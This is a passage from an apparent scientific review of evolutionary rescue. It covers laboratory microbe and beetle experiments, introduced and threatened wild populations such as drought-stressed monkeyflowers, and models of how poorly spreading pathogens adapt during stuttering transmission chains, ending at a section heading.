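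The speed of environmental change can also affect which mutations spread. When Collins and de Meaux (2009) reduced the supply of phosphate to *Chlamydomonas*, a rapid reduction favored a few mutations of large effect, while a slower one favored more mutations of smaller effect. The later model by Osmond and colleagues is consistent with this result.

### Movement between populations

In 2011 Bell and Gonzalez extended their yeast experiment to groups of populations. Each well on a plate held one population, and the salt concentration increased from one side of the plate to the other. The environment deteriorated at one of three rates. Some populations were isolated, while others exchanged cells with neighboring wells or with the whole group. According to a McGill University news release, a robot worked day and night for several months to follow more than 2,000 populations.

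Yeast could spread across a plate only if populations at the salty edge adapted. Bell reports that such rescues were about twice as common when yeast moved between neighboring wells, although only 5% of each population moved per growth cycle. Migrants from a slightly less salty well can bring mutations that provide some salt tolerance, so the yeast can adapt to the gradient in steps. Gradual deterioration in conditions also favored adaptation.

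The researchers then abruptly exposed the populations to lethal conditions. Populations that had already experienced worsening conditions were more likely to survive, but movement between populations had only a small effect at this stage, according to Bell's later review. Chevin and colleagues remarked that the speed of change and the connections between populations interacted in complex ways that nobody had yet linked to specific predictions.

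Larger numbers of immigrants made rescue more likely in *Pseudomonas* exposed to rifampicin. Perron and colleagues (2008) added bacteria from a source that had never been exposed to the drug. Populations without immigrants often died out, while those that received at least as many immigrants as their own cells carried over after each growth cycle always survived. Increasing the drug slowly made rescue more likely when there were few immigrants but made no difference when there were many. Most immigrants from an unexposed source are sensitive to the drug, so they helped because a few were resistant.

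More migration may not always make rescue more likely. *Evolutionary rescue in structured populations* models a species spread across islands and finds that the chance of rescue generally does not rise or fall steadily as migration increases. In some cases, rescue is more likely when the whole habitat deteriorates quickly, because the mutants then face less competition from the wild type. This happens mainly when migration and competition are both strong. In the yeast experiment, by contrast, slower deterioration helped.

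### Does earlier stress prepare a population?

A population that has lived with mild stress may cope better with severe stress of the same kind, since some mutations help with both. Gonzalez and Bell (2013) tested this in *Evolutionary rescue and adaptation to abrupt environmental change*. They kept hundreds of populations of baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, and its wild relative *S. paradoxus* at various sublethal salt concentrations for about 100 generations. They then moved them all to 150 grams of salt per liter, which is lethal to the ancestors.

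The saltier the earlier conditions were, the more often baker's yeast survived the final move, whereas its wild relative survived less often. Bell tentatively attributes the difference to baker's yeast tolerating much more salt from the start.

The experiment showed that earlier exposure to salt can lower the chance of rescue, possibly because it reduces population size. Exposure favors tolerant mutants, but it also leaves fewer cells in which new mutations can arise. Gonzalez and Bell note that a tolerant strain keeps larger numbers under severe stress and has less adapting left to do. In a sensitive strain, the loss of cells could outweigh the benefit of selection, though the experiment did not establish that this was the cause.

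Adapting to one stress may also leave a population less able to survive a different one. Lachapelle and colleagues (2017) found that *Chlamydomonas* populations that had already undergone rescue were more likely to die out under a new kind of stress than populations from favorable conditions. Samani and Bell (2016) found that yeast populations that had survived on food they could barely use were more likely than others to die out immediately after a new stress began, but the survivors were more likely to be rescued in later generations. The earlier stress had apparently weakened the cells' immediate response but improved the populations' ability to evolve.

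Theory is a weaker guide to repeated rescue than to the effects of population size. A rescued population may have lost much of its genetic variation, which would make a second rescue harder. It might also have gained a higher mutation rate, which could make a second rescue easier. Bell noted in 2017 that theorists had hardly explored either possibility.

### Crowded colonies

Most of these experiments grow cells in well-mixed liquid, but many infections and tumors are dense masses in which cells push against their neighbors. Aif, Appold and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary rescue of resistant mutants is governed by a balance*, studied such crowding in yeast colonies growing on a flat surface. They use "evolutionary rescue" in a different sense, because the colony as a whole was growing and the lineages in danger were drug-resistant cells that grew slightly more slowly than the sensitive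 cells around them. A second, compensatory mutation could restore the resistant cells' growth, so the process is closer to crossing a fitness valley than to saving a declining population.

Each colony began with 10% resistant and 90% sensitive cells. The researchers gave the resistant cells a disadvantage of about 1.3%, measured by how quickly their share of the colony's edge narrowed. They engineered the cells so that the compensatory mutation changed their color from red to cyan, which let them follow about 10,000 resistant lineages under the microscope and see when each acquired the mutation.

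Ten times as many slower-growing lineages acquired a second mutation and lasted to the end of the experiment as in a simple model that applied their full growth disadvantage. These lineages survived for a surprisingly long time as streaks about 50 micrometers wide. The edge of a round colony lengthens as the colony expands, which widens every lineage along it, but competition with faster neighbors narrows the slower ones. Competition has less effect on narrow lineages because neighboring cells in a dense colony carry them along. The widening and narrowing therefore balance at a small, stable width, which gives the lineage more time to acquire the second mutation.

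When the researchers applied the drug on day five, compensatory mutations did not detectably increase the number of resistant lineages that regrew, but by day nine they clearly did. In untreated colonies, lineages that could readily acquire compensatory mutations were about 2.5 times as likely to survive to the end of the experiment as lineages that almost never acquired them.

Because the researchers chose the mutation rate, the experiment does not show how often such mutations occur in real infections or tumors. Dead yeast cells also keep their shape and take up space after treatment, which may hold back survivors that would spread more freely elsewhere. But the results do show a limit of the branching-process calculations. These treat lineages as independent of their neighbors, so they may greatly underestimate how long a slightly harmful intermediate can last where cells are packed together.

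### Whole communities

Low-Décarie and colleagues (2015) tested entire microbial communities taken from soils and sediments. They diluted some of the samples tenfold or a hundredfold to reduce the number of species, then grew them in wells with different amounts of glucose and the herbicide dalapon. After several growth cycles, they transferred every community to a dalapon concentration that was lethal to the original community.

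Communities recovered more often if they had started with more diversity, already experienced intermediate levels of herbicide, or exchanged cells with other wells. These factors also help single species recover, but Bell defines community rescue differently, as the return of a property such as productivity, whether or not the species change. A community can therefore recover even after losing many of its species.

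Some of the recovery might have come from tolerant species replacing sensitive ones rather than from adaptation. Bell attributes the recovery partly to adaptation because the severe stress initially eliminated every species. The experiment did not track each species separately, so it cannot show how often living in a community helps or harms a species.

### From microbes to other organisms

According to the Macmillan student exercise, it is reasonable to expect similar results in plants, insects and mammals, because all living things have DNA and undergo natural selection. That argument supports the general principles, but the population sizes are very different. Even the "small" *Pseudomonas* populations had at least 400 million cells. If one birth in a million produces a rescue mutation, 400 million cells produce 400 mutants per generation, while 400 animals produce one every 2,500 generations.

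Bell therefore expects large microbial populations to rely mainly on new mutations, and small populations of long-lived animals and plants to rely almost entirely on standing variation. Experiments that start from a single clone test rescue by new mutations and reveal little about rescue from standing variation. Sexual algae and mixed bacterial populations are better models of rescue from standing variation, but they are still far more numerous than most threatened animals.

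Inbreeding and Allee effects caused by a lack of mates can endanger small animal populations, but they do not affect microbes that reproduce by dividing. Larger organisms may also differ from microbes in how much they can adjust their bodies or behavior during their lifetimes, so experiments on microbes may give a wrong estimate of how much larger organisms rely on such adjustments rather than on genetic change.

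Another limitation is that a bacterium in a well encounters little besides the drug, whereas in a patient it also encounters an immune system and tissues that respond to it. *Effects of Extreme Climatic Events on Evolutionary Processes* adds that wild populations often face several human-made stresses at once, and sometimes one extreme event after another. Experiments on successive stresses suggest that surviving one stress may make the next more dangerous, but they cover only a few species and combinations of stress.

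Some experiments on larger organisms have produced similar results. In one described by Chevin and colleagues, monkeyflowers (*Mimulus guttatus*) grown without pollinators evolved within a few generations to fertilize themselves much more often, and they became about as fertile as plants that still had pollinators. Diverse populations of flour beetles have recovered on a poor food source where populations from a single strain died out. These experiments take longer and allow fewer replicates, so they give less precise estimates of the chance of rescue.

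Bell considers the lack of field experiments the most serious shortcoming of the research. He proposes large arrays of artificial ponds and similar enclosures, which on a logarithmic scale would be about halfway in size between a laboratory well and a small lake. Researchers could use them to count extinctions and recoveries among many replicate populations that live among predators, prey and competitors.

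## Have introduced or threatened populations in nature been saved by adapting?

A few seeds that land in unsuitable soil face the same problem as an established population whose soil has gone bad. In both cases, deaths exceed births, and the population will disappear unless it adapts. Holt, Barfield and Gomulkiewicz therefore apply the models of sudden environmental change to introduced species in *Theories of Niche Conservatism and Evolution*. The main difference is that founders are usually few, so they carry fewer genetic variants and have less time to adapt.

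Ecologists call a habitat a sink if a species cannot replace itself there without immigration, and a source if it can. Holt and colleagues describe an experiment in which Levin and Clay (1984) took the annual plant *Phlox drummondii*, which grows in loose sandy loam, and sowed it in denser soils nearby. The plants produced far fewer seeds than the researchers had sown. Every population died out, although the one in the soil most like the plant's usual soil did best.

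Holt and colleagues also simulated groups of founders in a sink, where survival depended on a trait controlled by many genes. Groups whose average trait value was by chance closer to the new optimum were more likely to survive. But the averages of surviving and failed groups overlapped widely, so even precise measurements of the founders would have been poor predictors of which groups survived.

### How immigration helps and hinders

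Immigrants can keep a population going in a sink. In the earlier example of demographic rescue, ten immigrants per generation held the population at about 100. With a rescue mutation rate of one in a million, those 100 individuals would produce a rescue mutant only once in 10,000 generations. But if one in 1,000 individuals in the source already carries the mutation, immigrants bring in a copy every 100 generations on average.

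Repeated arrivals also give a species more chances to establish, as they do for a pathogen that keeps passing from animals to people. In simulations by Holt and colleagues, 19 of 11,000 founder groups adapted and survived in one harsh sink habitat. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is about 16% in 100 independent attempts and 82% in 1,000.

A mutant can spread in a sink only if its absolute fitness is above one, a stricter condition than in a closed population. In the first section's example, a variant with an absolute fitness of 0.95 took over a closed population because the wild type declined faster. In a sink, immigrants replace the wild type's losses every generation, so the wild type holds steady while the same variant dwindles.

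In sexual species, immigrants also mate with better-adapted residents and dilute their adaptations, which biologists call swamping. Peniston, Barfield and Holt (2019), in *Pulsed Immigration Events Can Facilitate Adaptation to Harsh Sink Environments*, give an equation for how the average of a many-gene trait changes under selection and immigration. Suppose selection closes 5% of the remaining distance to the local optimum each generation. If 0.5% of the breeding adults are new immigrants, the average stalls after covering about 91% of the distance. If 5% are immigrants, it stalls about halfway, and if 50% are, it stalls after only 5% of the distance.

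While a population is small, immigrants make up a large share of it and hold back adaptation by mixing their genes with those of residents. Once the population begins to grow, the same number of immigrants makes up a smaller share, which allows further adaptation and growth. A long wait can therefore end in a sudden change. Peniston and colleagues found that spacing out the same total number of immigrants often made adaptation more likely, because selection could act undisturbed between arrivals. Clonal organisms avoid this problem because immigrants and residents do not mix genes.

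Immigration can also cause crowding, which lowers every individual's absolute fitness and may push a promising mutant's fitness below one. Gomulkiewicz, Holt and Barfield conclude in *The Effects of Density Dependence and Immigration on Local Adaptation* that beneficial variants establish most readily at intermediate rates of immigration.

### Adding beetles to failing populations

Red flour beetles (*Tribolium castaneum*) take about a month per generation and live in small boxes of flour, so researchers can watch many populations decline at once. *Three types of rescue can avert extinction in a changing environment* (Hufbauer, Szűcs and colleagues, 2015) compared demographic, genetic and evolutionary rescue in 244 such populations. The researchers founded each population with 50 or 150 beetles and, after a few generations on wheat flour, switched the food to corn, which made numbers fall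 sharply. They then left some populations alone and gave the others 11 to 33 similar beetles, one to three beetles from a different lineage, or both.

Marshall's *CU research IDs new strategy to fight species extinction* reports that about half of the beetle populations left alone were extinct after six generations, while some of the others adapted and rebounded without help. University of Colorado Boulder's *Rescuing species from extinction* (2015) reports that adding one to three beetles from another lineage and adding many similar beetles both reduced extinction, and that their effects were additive. Adding beetles from another lineage substantially raised fitness and population size over the six generations. Adding many similar beetles gave large populations a lasting benefit but did less for small ones.

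The new beetles could have helped by relieving inbreeding or by supplying variants that suited the corn diet, or both. Later experiments suggest that the benefit depends on what the population lacks. Durkee, Olazcuaga and colleagues (2024), in *Immigration delays but does not prevent adaptation following environmental change*, began with a genetically mixed stock and put 50 beetles in each box with an insecticide. At the dose they used, a population that would otherwise have roughly doubled each generation shrank to about 40% of its size. Each population then received zero, one or five immigrants per generation from a source that had never been exposed to the insecticide.

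After seven generations, 20.8% of the populations without immigrants had died out, compared with 24.0% of those with one immigrant per generation and 20.0% of those with five. With only about 25 populations per treatment, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Populations without immigrants regained a higher growth rate one generation earlier, which fits the theory of swamping, but all three groups adapted. In *Tests of evolutionary and genetic rescue using flour beetles*, Lewis, Pointer and colleagues (2024) found no evidence that larger numbers or immigration rescued populations kept at 38°C, although hybrid offspring generally lived longer in the heat.

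None of these comparisons includes a population that could not evolve. *The power of evolutionary rescue is constrained by genetic load* describes an experiment that included such populations. The researchers founded populations of 10 or 40 beetles in new environments and let some evolve. In the others, they replaced every beetle each generation with one from a large population in the original environment, which kept the numbers the same but removed any adaptation. The evolving populations died out less often and grew larger for the first four or five generations.

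The beetles' performance then declined. Crossing beetles from different populations restored it, so the likely cause was harmful mutations that had become common through genetic drift. Researchers who stopped counting after four generations would have recorded a successful rescue and missed the later decline.

### Why do introduced species often spread only after a delay?

Many introduced species stay rare and local for a long time and then spread rapidly. Holt and colleagues suggest that some need this time to adapt. If a population starts just below replacement and slowly adapts, its size would follow a shallow U-shaped curve, which could look flat if the counts were imprecise.

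Adaptation can also speed up an invasion that was never in danger of failing, and a small increase in growth rate makes the most difference to populations that grow slowly. In a uniform landscape, the speed of spread is proportional to the square root of the population's growth rate when it is rare. An increase in growth from 1% to 2% per generation therefore makes the species spread 41% faster, while an increase from 9% to 10% makes it spread only 5% faster.

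A delay can appear even if the species itself doesn't change. Ten individuals whose numbers grow by 5% per generation take about 94 generations to reach 1,000, but only 47 more to reach 10,000. If people rarely notice the species until there are 1,000, it will seem to stay rare for a long time and then increase suddenly. An Allee effect can also hold a small population back until more immigrants or a few good years raise it above the threshold. The habitat may also become more favorable, for example when people clear land or the climate warms.

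Holt and colleagues predict longer delays where the new environment differs more from the old one. That pattern would be weak evidence for adaptation, because a poorly matched species would grow more slowly even without evolving. As a stronger test, they propose moving individuals between the site of first introduction and the places the species reached later. If the species adapted before it spread, individuals from the later sites should do better there than individuals from the original site, and the two groups should differ genetically.

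An experiment with spider mites shows that a delay before a population grows is not enough to show that adaptation caused the growth. *Transient local adaptation and source–sink dynamics in experimental populations* followed mites on islands that held both cucumber plants, which suited them, and pepper plants, which were a sink. The density on pepper stayed at about five adult females per square centimeter for two months and then rose steeply. The mites did adapt to pepper for a time, but immigration from cucumber may explain much of the rise, because the density on cucumber rose steeply at the same moment and mites established on pepper only where cucumber was also available.

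### The genetic paradox of invasion

Small founding populations should be inbred and have little genetic variation, yet many introduced species thrive and adapt to their new surroundings. Biologists call this the genetic paradox of invasion.

A small founding group loses rare variants much more readily than it loses overall genetic diversity, measured as the chance that two randomly chosen copies of a gene differ. In a diploid species, N founders are expected to retain a share 1 − 1/(2N) of the source's diversity. The values in the table apply to founders that are a random sample of the source.

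| Founders | Diversity kept | Chance of missing a variant with a frequency of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 96% |
| 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 50 | 99% | 37% |
| 150 | 99.7% | 5% |

Ten founders can therefore still adapt through traits that many common variants influence, but they will probably lack any given rare variant that could rescue them. A population that then grows quickly loses little more diversity, while one that stays at ten individuals for another 20 generations keeps only about 36% of what it had. Invaders that arrive in suitable habitat avoid most of this loss, but those that need rescue do not, because they begin by shrinking.

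Some invaders have more genetic variation than the paradox assumes. People often introduce a species several times from different places, and a mixture of source populations can hold more variation than any one of them. Occasional immigrants can also add variation. Holt and colleagues cite the large ground finches on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major, where a single pair founded the population. Over the next 15 years, the number of gene variants doubled, probably because a few birds kept arriving from other islands.

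Other invaders may not need to adapt. The new climate may resemble the old one, or they may have left behind the predators and parasites that used to limit them. The evidence is also biased, because biologists mostly study introductions that succeeded.

Losing variation can still harm a population. Olazcuaga, Lincke and colleagues (2023), in *Population demographic history and evolutionary rescue*, put 80 flour beetle populations in a stressful environment. More than 20% of those that had earlier passed through a bottleneck (a period of very low numbers) died out, while none of those from a consistently large population did.

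### Evidence from wild populations

*Conservation through the lens of (mal)adaptation* describes examples of evolutionary rescue in conservation as rare. Its best-documented cases outside the laboratory are rats and rabbits that evolved resistance to the agents people used to control them. Both were pests and were far more numerous than most threatened animals.

Killifish, small fish of coastal marshes, are among the strongest other cases. Gulf killifish in heavily polluted Texas waters acquired resistance variants by interbreeding with Atlantic killifish. This is good evidence of inherited adaptation, and it shows that a population can gain a rescue variant from another species rather than from a new mutation. It is weaker evidence of rescue because past population sizes are harder to reconstruct than genetic changes. *Evolutionary rescue during extreme drought*, a 2024 preprint by Anstett,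 Anstett and colleagues, describes the connection between genetic change and population size in the killifish studies as indirect.

The silent crickets of Kauai adapted quickly in the wild. The spread of *flatwing* proves that silent males had higher relative fitness, but not that singing males had an absolute fitness below one.

The scarlet monkeyflower (*Mimulus cardinalis*), a streamside plant of western North America, is the case with the most complete record of both genetics and population size. Anstett and colleagues surveyed 19 populations from 2010 to 2018, a period that included California's extreme drought of 2012 to 2015. They estimated from survival, growth and reproduction that 15 of the populations declined during the drought. Lower winter rainfall was associated with lower population growth.

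To look for adaptation, the researchers sequenced 347 plants from 55 populations sampled before the drought and found 605 places in the genome where variants were associated with local climate. They then followed 374 of these places in 11 populations from 2010 to 2016. In three populations, variants typical of hot, dry places increased more than genetic drift was likely to explain. In four of the seven central and northern populations, these variants typically became less common, perhaps because plants there cope with drought differently.

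After the drought, 14 of the 19 populations had average growth above replacement, while three remained locally extinct. Populations in which the dry-climate variants had increased most also grew fastest, and the size of that increase accounted for about 46% of the differences in growth. Genetic diversity across the whole genome did not predict recovery. This is relevant to the genetic paradox because overall diversity may be a poor measure of diversity in the variants that matter for survival. The southern monkeyflowers had more diversity overall than the northern ones but less at the climate-associated sites.

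Anstett and colleagues considered whether the plants recovered simply because the drought ended. Populations with wetter and cooler weather afterwards did not grow faster, and those that had declined most did not rebound more strongly. Better weather is therefore a poor explanation for the differences between populations. But an unadapted population might still have stopped declining once the extreme drought was over. The main correlation also uses at most 11 populations, so another difference between them could explain it.

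The preprint's abstract claimed to demonstrate evolutionary rescue in the wild. The abstract of the version published in *Science*, *Rapid evolution predicts demographic recovery after extreme drought* (Anstett, Anstett and colleagues, 2026), claims only to show that such rescue is possible. The published wording fits the evidence better, because the study makes a strong case that adaptation helped some populations recover, but not that they would have died out without it.

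### How could anyone show that a population would have died out?

To demonstrate rescue, researchers would need to measure the absolute fitness of the unadapted type in the conditions that the survivors faced. For monkeyflowers, they could sow seeds from before the drought beside seeds from the survivors in dry natural sites and count the offspring each plant leaves. The old type would have to average less than one offspring per plant, and the new type more than one. Researchers would also have to show that such conditions last long enough to eliminate the old type, given its numbers and any immigration.

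Few species leave seeds or eggs that biologists can store and revive. For the others, researchers can compare similar populations with and without the variant, if any without it still exist. *Evolutionary rescue beyond the models* (2013) identifies measuring inheritance and absolute fitness outside the laboratory as a central challenge for the field.

Introduced species could provide many natural replicates if biologists knew about the failures. But nobody is watching for a few insects that escape from a shipping container, and if they die out within a month, they leave nothing to find. If the simulation in which 19 of 11,000 founding groups survived had played out in the wild, an observer would probably have learned only about the 19 and might have concluded that the species adapts easily.

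Deliberate releases are the main exception, because people who stock game birds or fish, or release insects to control pests, often record what they released and where. These records show that releases succeed more often when they involve more individuals and more attempts. Evolutionary rescue would produce this pattern, but so would the greater risk that small populations die out by chance. To distinguish between these explanations, Holt and colleagues would want to know where the founders came from, how many there were, how much relevant genetic variation they carried, and how far the new conditions differed from the old. They add that the theory would be in serious doubt if many invasions turned out to have begun with rare, small introductions into harsh environments.

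## How can a pathogen that spreads too poorly to persist become an epidemic?

An animal virus that infects a person is much like a seed that lands in unsuitable soil. If its R0 in people is below one, it dies out after a short run of transmission known as a stuttering chain. Animals may infect more people later, but those infections can't start an epidemic unless the virus, its hosts or their surroundings change.

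Antia, Regoes and colleagues (2003), in *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases*, modeled how a pathogen could adapt during these chains of transmission. Researchers had mostly attributed new epidemics to ecological changes, such as closer contact between people and animals, and often gave evolution a smaller role. In the model, an ecological change that raises R0 without bringing it above one cannot cause an epidemic directly, but it lengthens the chains, giving the pathogen more chances to adapt.

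### When one change is enough

In the simplest model, each case infects a Poisson-distributed number of people with a mean of R0. Each new infection has a chance μ of being an adapted strain with an R0 above one. μ depends on both the mutation rate and the chance that a mutant multiplies inside the patient and reaches the next person.

Like any subcritical lineage, the average chain has 1/(1 − R0) members, of which R0/(1 − R0) come after the first case. A fraction μ of these later cases carry the adapted strain, and each of these has a chance P of starting a chain that lasts. The chance of emergence per introduction is then

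P(emergence) ≈ μ × R0/(1 − R0) × P

This is the rescue calculation for a population that starts with one individual and declines at a rate of 1 − R0.

If the adapted strain has an R0 of 1.5, P is about 58%. With μ at one in 1,000, a pathogen with an initial R0 of 0.5 has about a 0.06% chance of emergence per introduction, because each introduction causes one later case on average. An initial R0 of 0.9 leads to nine later cases on average and raises the chance to about 0.5%. The second pathogen is therefore nine times as likely to become an epidemic, although neither could persist without adapting.

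Most of this difference comes from a few long transmission chains. At an R0 of 0.9, only about 17% of introductions lead to more than ten cases, but those chains contain about 86% of all transmissions. A typical introduction therefore gives the pathogen little chance to adapt.

The adapted strain's R0 matters less. Antia and colleagues compared values of 1.2, 1.5 and 1,000, and the chance of emergence changed only about threefold. This is because P, the probability that one infection with the adapted strain starts an epidemic, is 31%, 58% and practically 100% for these values.

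Alexander and Day (2010), in *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, point out that the approximation requires a small μ and an initial R0 that is not too close to one. When R0 is 0.9, it is accurate to within a few percent. When R0 is 0.99, it gives a 5.8% chance of an epidemic, while solving the extinction equations gives about 2.5%. The approximation is too high because it counts every adapted case as a separate chance of an epidemic, but near an R0 of one, many of those cases occur together in a few very long chains of transmission.

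### When the pathogen needs several changes

In Antia and colleagues' jackpot model, only the last change the pathogen needs improves transmission. If it needs two changes, the factor μ × R0/(1 − R0) applies twice. The table uses the same μ and adapted R0 as before.

| Initial R0 | Average cases per introduction | Chance of emergence, one change | Chance of emergence, two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
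| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1 in 6,900 | 1 in 27 million |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1 in 430 | 1 in 110,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 in 190 | 1 in 21,000 |

When a pathogen needs two evolutionary changes to cause an epidemic, raising its initial R0 from 0.5 to 0.9 makes emergence about 81 times as likely, because each step becomes about nine times as likely. Emergence is still far less likely than when the pathogen needs only one change.

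The outcome also depends on how well the intermediate strain spreads. If a pathogen started with an R0 of 0.5 and the intermediate's R0 were only 0.2, it would have to cross a fitness valley, and the chance of an epidemic would drop from 1 in 1.7 million to about 1 in 7 million. If the intermediate's R0 were instead 1, halfway between 0.5 and 1.5, each case would cause one new case on average, and the chance would rise to about 1 in 30,000.

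Some pathogens can also skip the intermediate stage. Two mutations may occur together, or a virus may pick up a block of genes from a related virus in the same patient. Alexander and Day found that even rare jumps could greatly increase the chance of emergence, especially when the early strains spread very poorly. If the initial R0 is 0.5 and one transmission in 100,000 produces a direct jump, the adapted strain is ten times as likely to arise through a jump as through two separate changes. At an R0 of 0.9, the two routes are about equally likely, because long chains of transmission help gradual adaptation more than they help jumps.

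A higher mutation rate usually helps a pathogen that spreads too poorly to persist, even if most mutations are harmful, because the pathogen will die out anyway without a beneficial one. Alexander and Day found an exception when the adapted strain barely replaces itself and can mutate back. For example, a strain with an R0 of 1.05 cannot persist if more than about 5% of its transmissions revert to the old, poorly spreading form.

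### How long each infection lasts

In the model of Antia and colleagues, a pathogen that never passes between people can never adapt to them. But a pathogen can also evolve inside one patient before it infects anyone else. Gandon, Hochberg and colleagues (2012), in *What limits the evolutionary emergence of pathogens?*, give a formula that includes both routes:

P(emergence) ≈ [1/(1 − R0)] × (uR0 + mL) × P

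Here u is the chance of an adaptive mutation at each transmission, m is the rate at which adapted variants take over inside a patient, and L is the average length of an infection. The first factor is the number of cases in the chain, and the second is the average number of adaptations per case.

Two pathogens with the same R0 can therefore have very different chances of emerging. If R0 is 0.5, u is one in 10,000 and m is one in 10,000 per day, emergence is about nine times as likely when infections last 50 days as when they last five. The longer infections don't lead to more cases, but the pathogen has ten times as long to adapt in each case.

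Gandon and colleagues credit the result to a 2005 model by Jean-Baptiste André and Troy Day, who showed that it still holds when infectiousness and the chance of recovery change during an infection. The milder of two pathogens with the same R0 may therefore be more likely to emerge, because its hosts stay alive and infectious for longer.

The formula assumes that an adapted variant takes over a patient instantly and spreads better between people. But the variants that multiply fastest inside a patient may spread less well between people. If they increasingly dominate as an infection goes on, a longer infection may not raise the chance of emergence.

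### Uneven transmission

If everyone were equally infectious, the number of people each case infects would follow a Poisson distribution, but that distribution usually fits outbreak data poorly. Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005) found in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* that, for a given average R0, uneven transmission makes early extinction more likely but makes the outbreaks that do take off larger.

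An adapted strain with an R0 of 1.5 might spread only through superspreaders, who make up one patient in ten and infect an average of 15 people each. Each superspreader then infects an average of 1.5 other superspreaders, so a chain that starts with a superspreader has a 58% chance of lasting, as before. But the first adapted case has only a 10% chance of being a superspreader, which lowers P to 5.8%.

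Superspreading does not reduce the average supply of adapted strains, because the average number of cases in a stuttering chain depends only on the average R0, however unevenly people transmit the infection. At an initial R0 of 0.9, each introduction still leads to an average of nine later cases and a nine in 1,000 chance of an adaptation. The tenfold reduction, from about 0.5% to 0.05%, comes entirely from the adapted strain's greater risk of early extinction.

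This agrees with a finding that Arinaminpathy and McLean (2009), in *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, draw from earlier work on differences between hosts. Before the pathogen has adapted, its chance of extinction depends more on the rate of adaptation than on those differences, which matter more once it has adapted.

### Who meets whom

Comparing populations at the same R0 can hide a danger of uneven contact. People with many contacts are more likely to catch an infection and have more people to pass it to, so they can raise R0 itself. Alexander and Day therefore compared populations in which the pathogen had the same chance of passing between any two people in contact. If that chance is T, then

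R0 = [k(1 + c²) − 1] × T

where k is the average number of contacts and c is the standard deviation of that number divided by its average. The −1 removes the person from whom the patient caught the infection.

In one of their examples, everyone has 30 contacts. In another, the average is also 30, but 90% of people have 15 contacts and the rest have 165. If an infected person has a 1% chance of infecting each contact, R0 is 0.29 in the first population and about 0.97 in the second. An animal that infects a randomly chosen person would cause an average of 0.4 later cases in the first population and 8.6 in the second, giving the pathogen about 20 times as many chances to adapt.

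The most dangerous contact pattern depends on how easily the pathogen spreads. When transmission is difficult, an infection may be able to persist only among a well-connected minority. When transmission is easy, an infection could spread almost anywhere, and people with few contacts make early extinction more likely because they may not pass it on. Alexander and Day therefore reach a different conclusion from models that hold R0 fixed, in which uneven transmission always favors extinction.

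Alexander and Day's calculation leaves out clusters of friends and relatives who all know one another. An infection soon runs out of new people in such clusters, so the researchers expect their model to give an upper limit on the risk.

### How repeated introductions add up

If introductions from animals are independent and each has a chance p of leading to an epidemic, the chance that at least one of n introductions does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In the one-change example, a pathogen with an R0 of 0.5 needs about 1,200 introductions for a 50% chance of causing an epidemic, while one with an R0 of 0.9 needs about 130.

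If conditions vary from place to place or over time, scattered introductions are more likely than clustered ones to include one in favorable conditions. Gandon and colleagues expect this to hold for evolving pathogens, although researchers had shown it only for pathogens that do not evolve. Clustering would help if infections did better when there were more of them, as in an Allee effect.

Some indirect evidence suggests that repeated contact matters. Gandon and colleagues cite studies in which geography strongly influenced which pathogens wild primates shared with humans and how rabies moved between North American bat species. But this evidence doesn't show that evolution was responsible, because frequent contact would also help a pathogen that could already spread in its new host.

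Some introductions may involve strains that are already adapted, the equivalent of standing genetic variation. *Reservoir population ecology, viral evolution and the risk of emerging infectious disease* models a variant that can spread between people but is less fit in its animal host, so mutation and selection keep it rare there. In the simple model above, such variants are a more likely source of an epidemic than mutation after introduction if their share of introductions exceeds μ × R0/(1 − R0), which is one in 1,000 at an R0 of 0.5.

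### Do failed introductions mean that a pathogen is harmless?

Arinaminpathy and McLean simulated a virus that initially could not spread between people and needed three adaptations to reach an R0 of 2. In one version, the first two adaptations raised R0 only to 0.1. One run took 6,173 introductions to produce an epidemic. Only 0.16% of the earlier outbreaks had more than two cases, so there was almost no sign in the case counts that an epidemic was coming. That run was unusually long, as the settings imply an average of about 2,200 introductions.

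In the other version, the second adaptation raised R0 to 0.9. Large outbreaks that died out on their own then often preceded an epidemic, which would have given health officials some warning. They might also have had many false alarms, because a pathogen can stay at that stage for a long time.

A long record of failed introductions can put an upper limit on the estimated risk of an epidemic, but it cannot prove that the risk is zero. Arinaminpathy and McLean calculated the highest chance of an epidemic per introduction at which a run of failures would still be at least 50% likely. It is about 0.7% after 100 failures and 0.07% after 1,000. They conclude that cases after the first 100 add little information, because the estimate has already fallen most of the way to zero. This understates the value of a longer record if introductions continue. Over the next 1,000 introductions, a chance of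 0.7% would lead to about seven epidemics on average if nothing else changed, while 0.07% would lead to fewer than one.

### Why lower an R0 that is already below one?

Reducing R0 from 0.9 to 0.5 prevents some illness and also removes most of a pathogen's opportunities to adapt. If pathogens could not evolve, the risk of an epidemic would be zero at either value.

In the example with an initial R0 of 0.9, a measure that prevents 20% of all transmissions lowers the initial R0 to 0.72 and the average number of later cases from nine to 2.6. It also lowers the adapted strain's R0 from 1.5 to 1.2, which reduces that strain's chance of starting a lasting chain from 58% to 31%. Together, these changes reduce the chance of emergence from 0.5% to 0.08%, a drop of more than 80%. Preventing 20% of the introductions from animals would reduce the expected number of epidemics by only 20%.

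The benefit is smaller for a pathogen that spreads very poorly. At an initial R0 of 0.2, the same measure reduces later cases by 24%, compared with 71% at 0.9. The measure would still make an adapted strain less likely to establish itself.

Shortening infections also reduces R0, because patients have less time to infect others. If treatment halves the infectious period of a pathogen with an R0 of 0.8, R0 falls to 0.4 and the average chain of transmission shrinks from 5 cases to 1.7. Each case also gives the pathogen half as many chances to adapt. In the formula of Gandon and colleagues, the chance of emergence therefore falls to one sixth of its original value, even if the treatment does nothing against the adapted strain. They recommend reducing R0 as far as possible and limiting contact with the animals that carry the pathogen.

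The same reasoning applies to an established disease once vaccination or drugs have pushed its R0 below one. Cases decline, but the pathogen can still adapt while some remain. *A general framework for modelling the impact of co-infections on pathogen evolution* extends the argument to live vaccines that spread weakly from person to person, such as the oral polio vaccine. Their R0 is below one by design, but they can evolve to spread more easily.

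## What do real outbreaks show about adaptation during short transmission chains?

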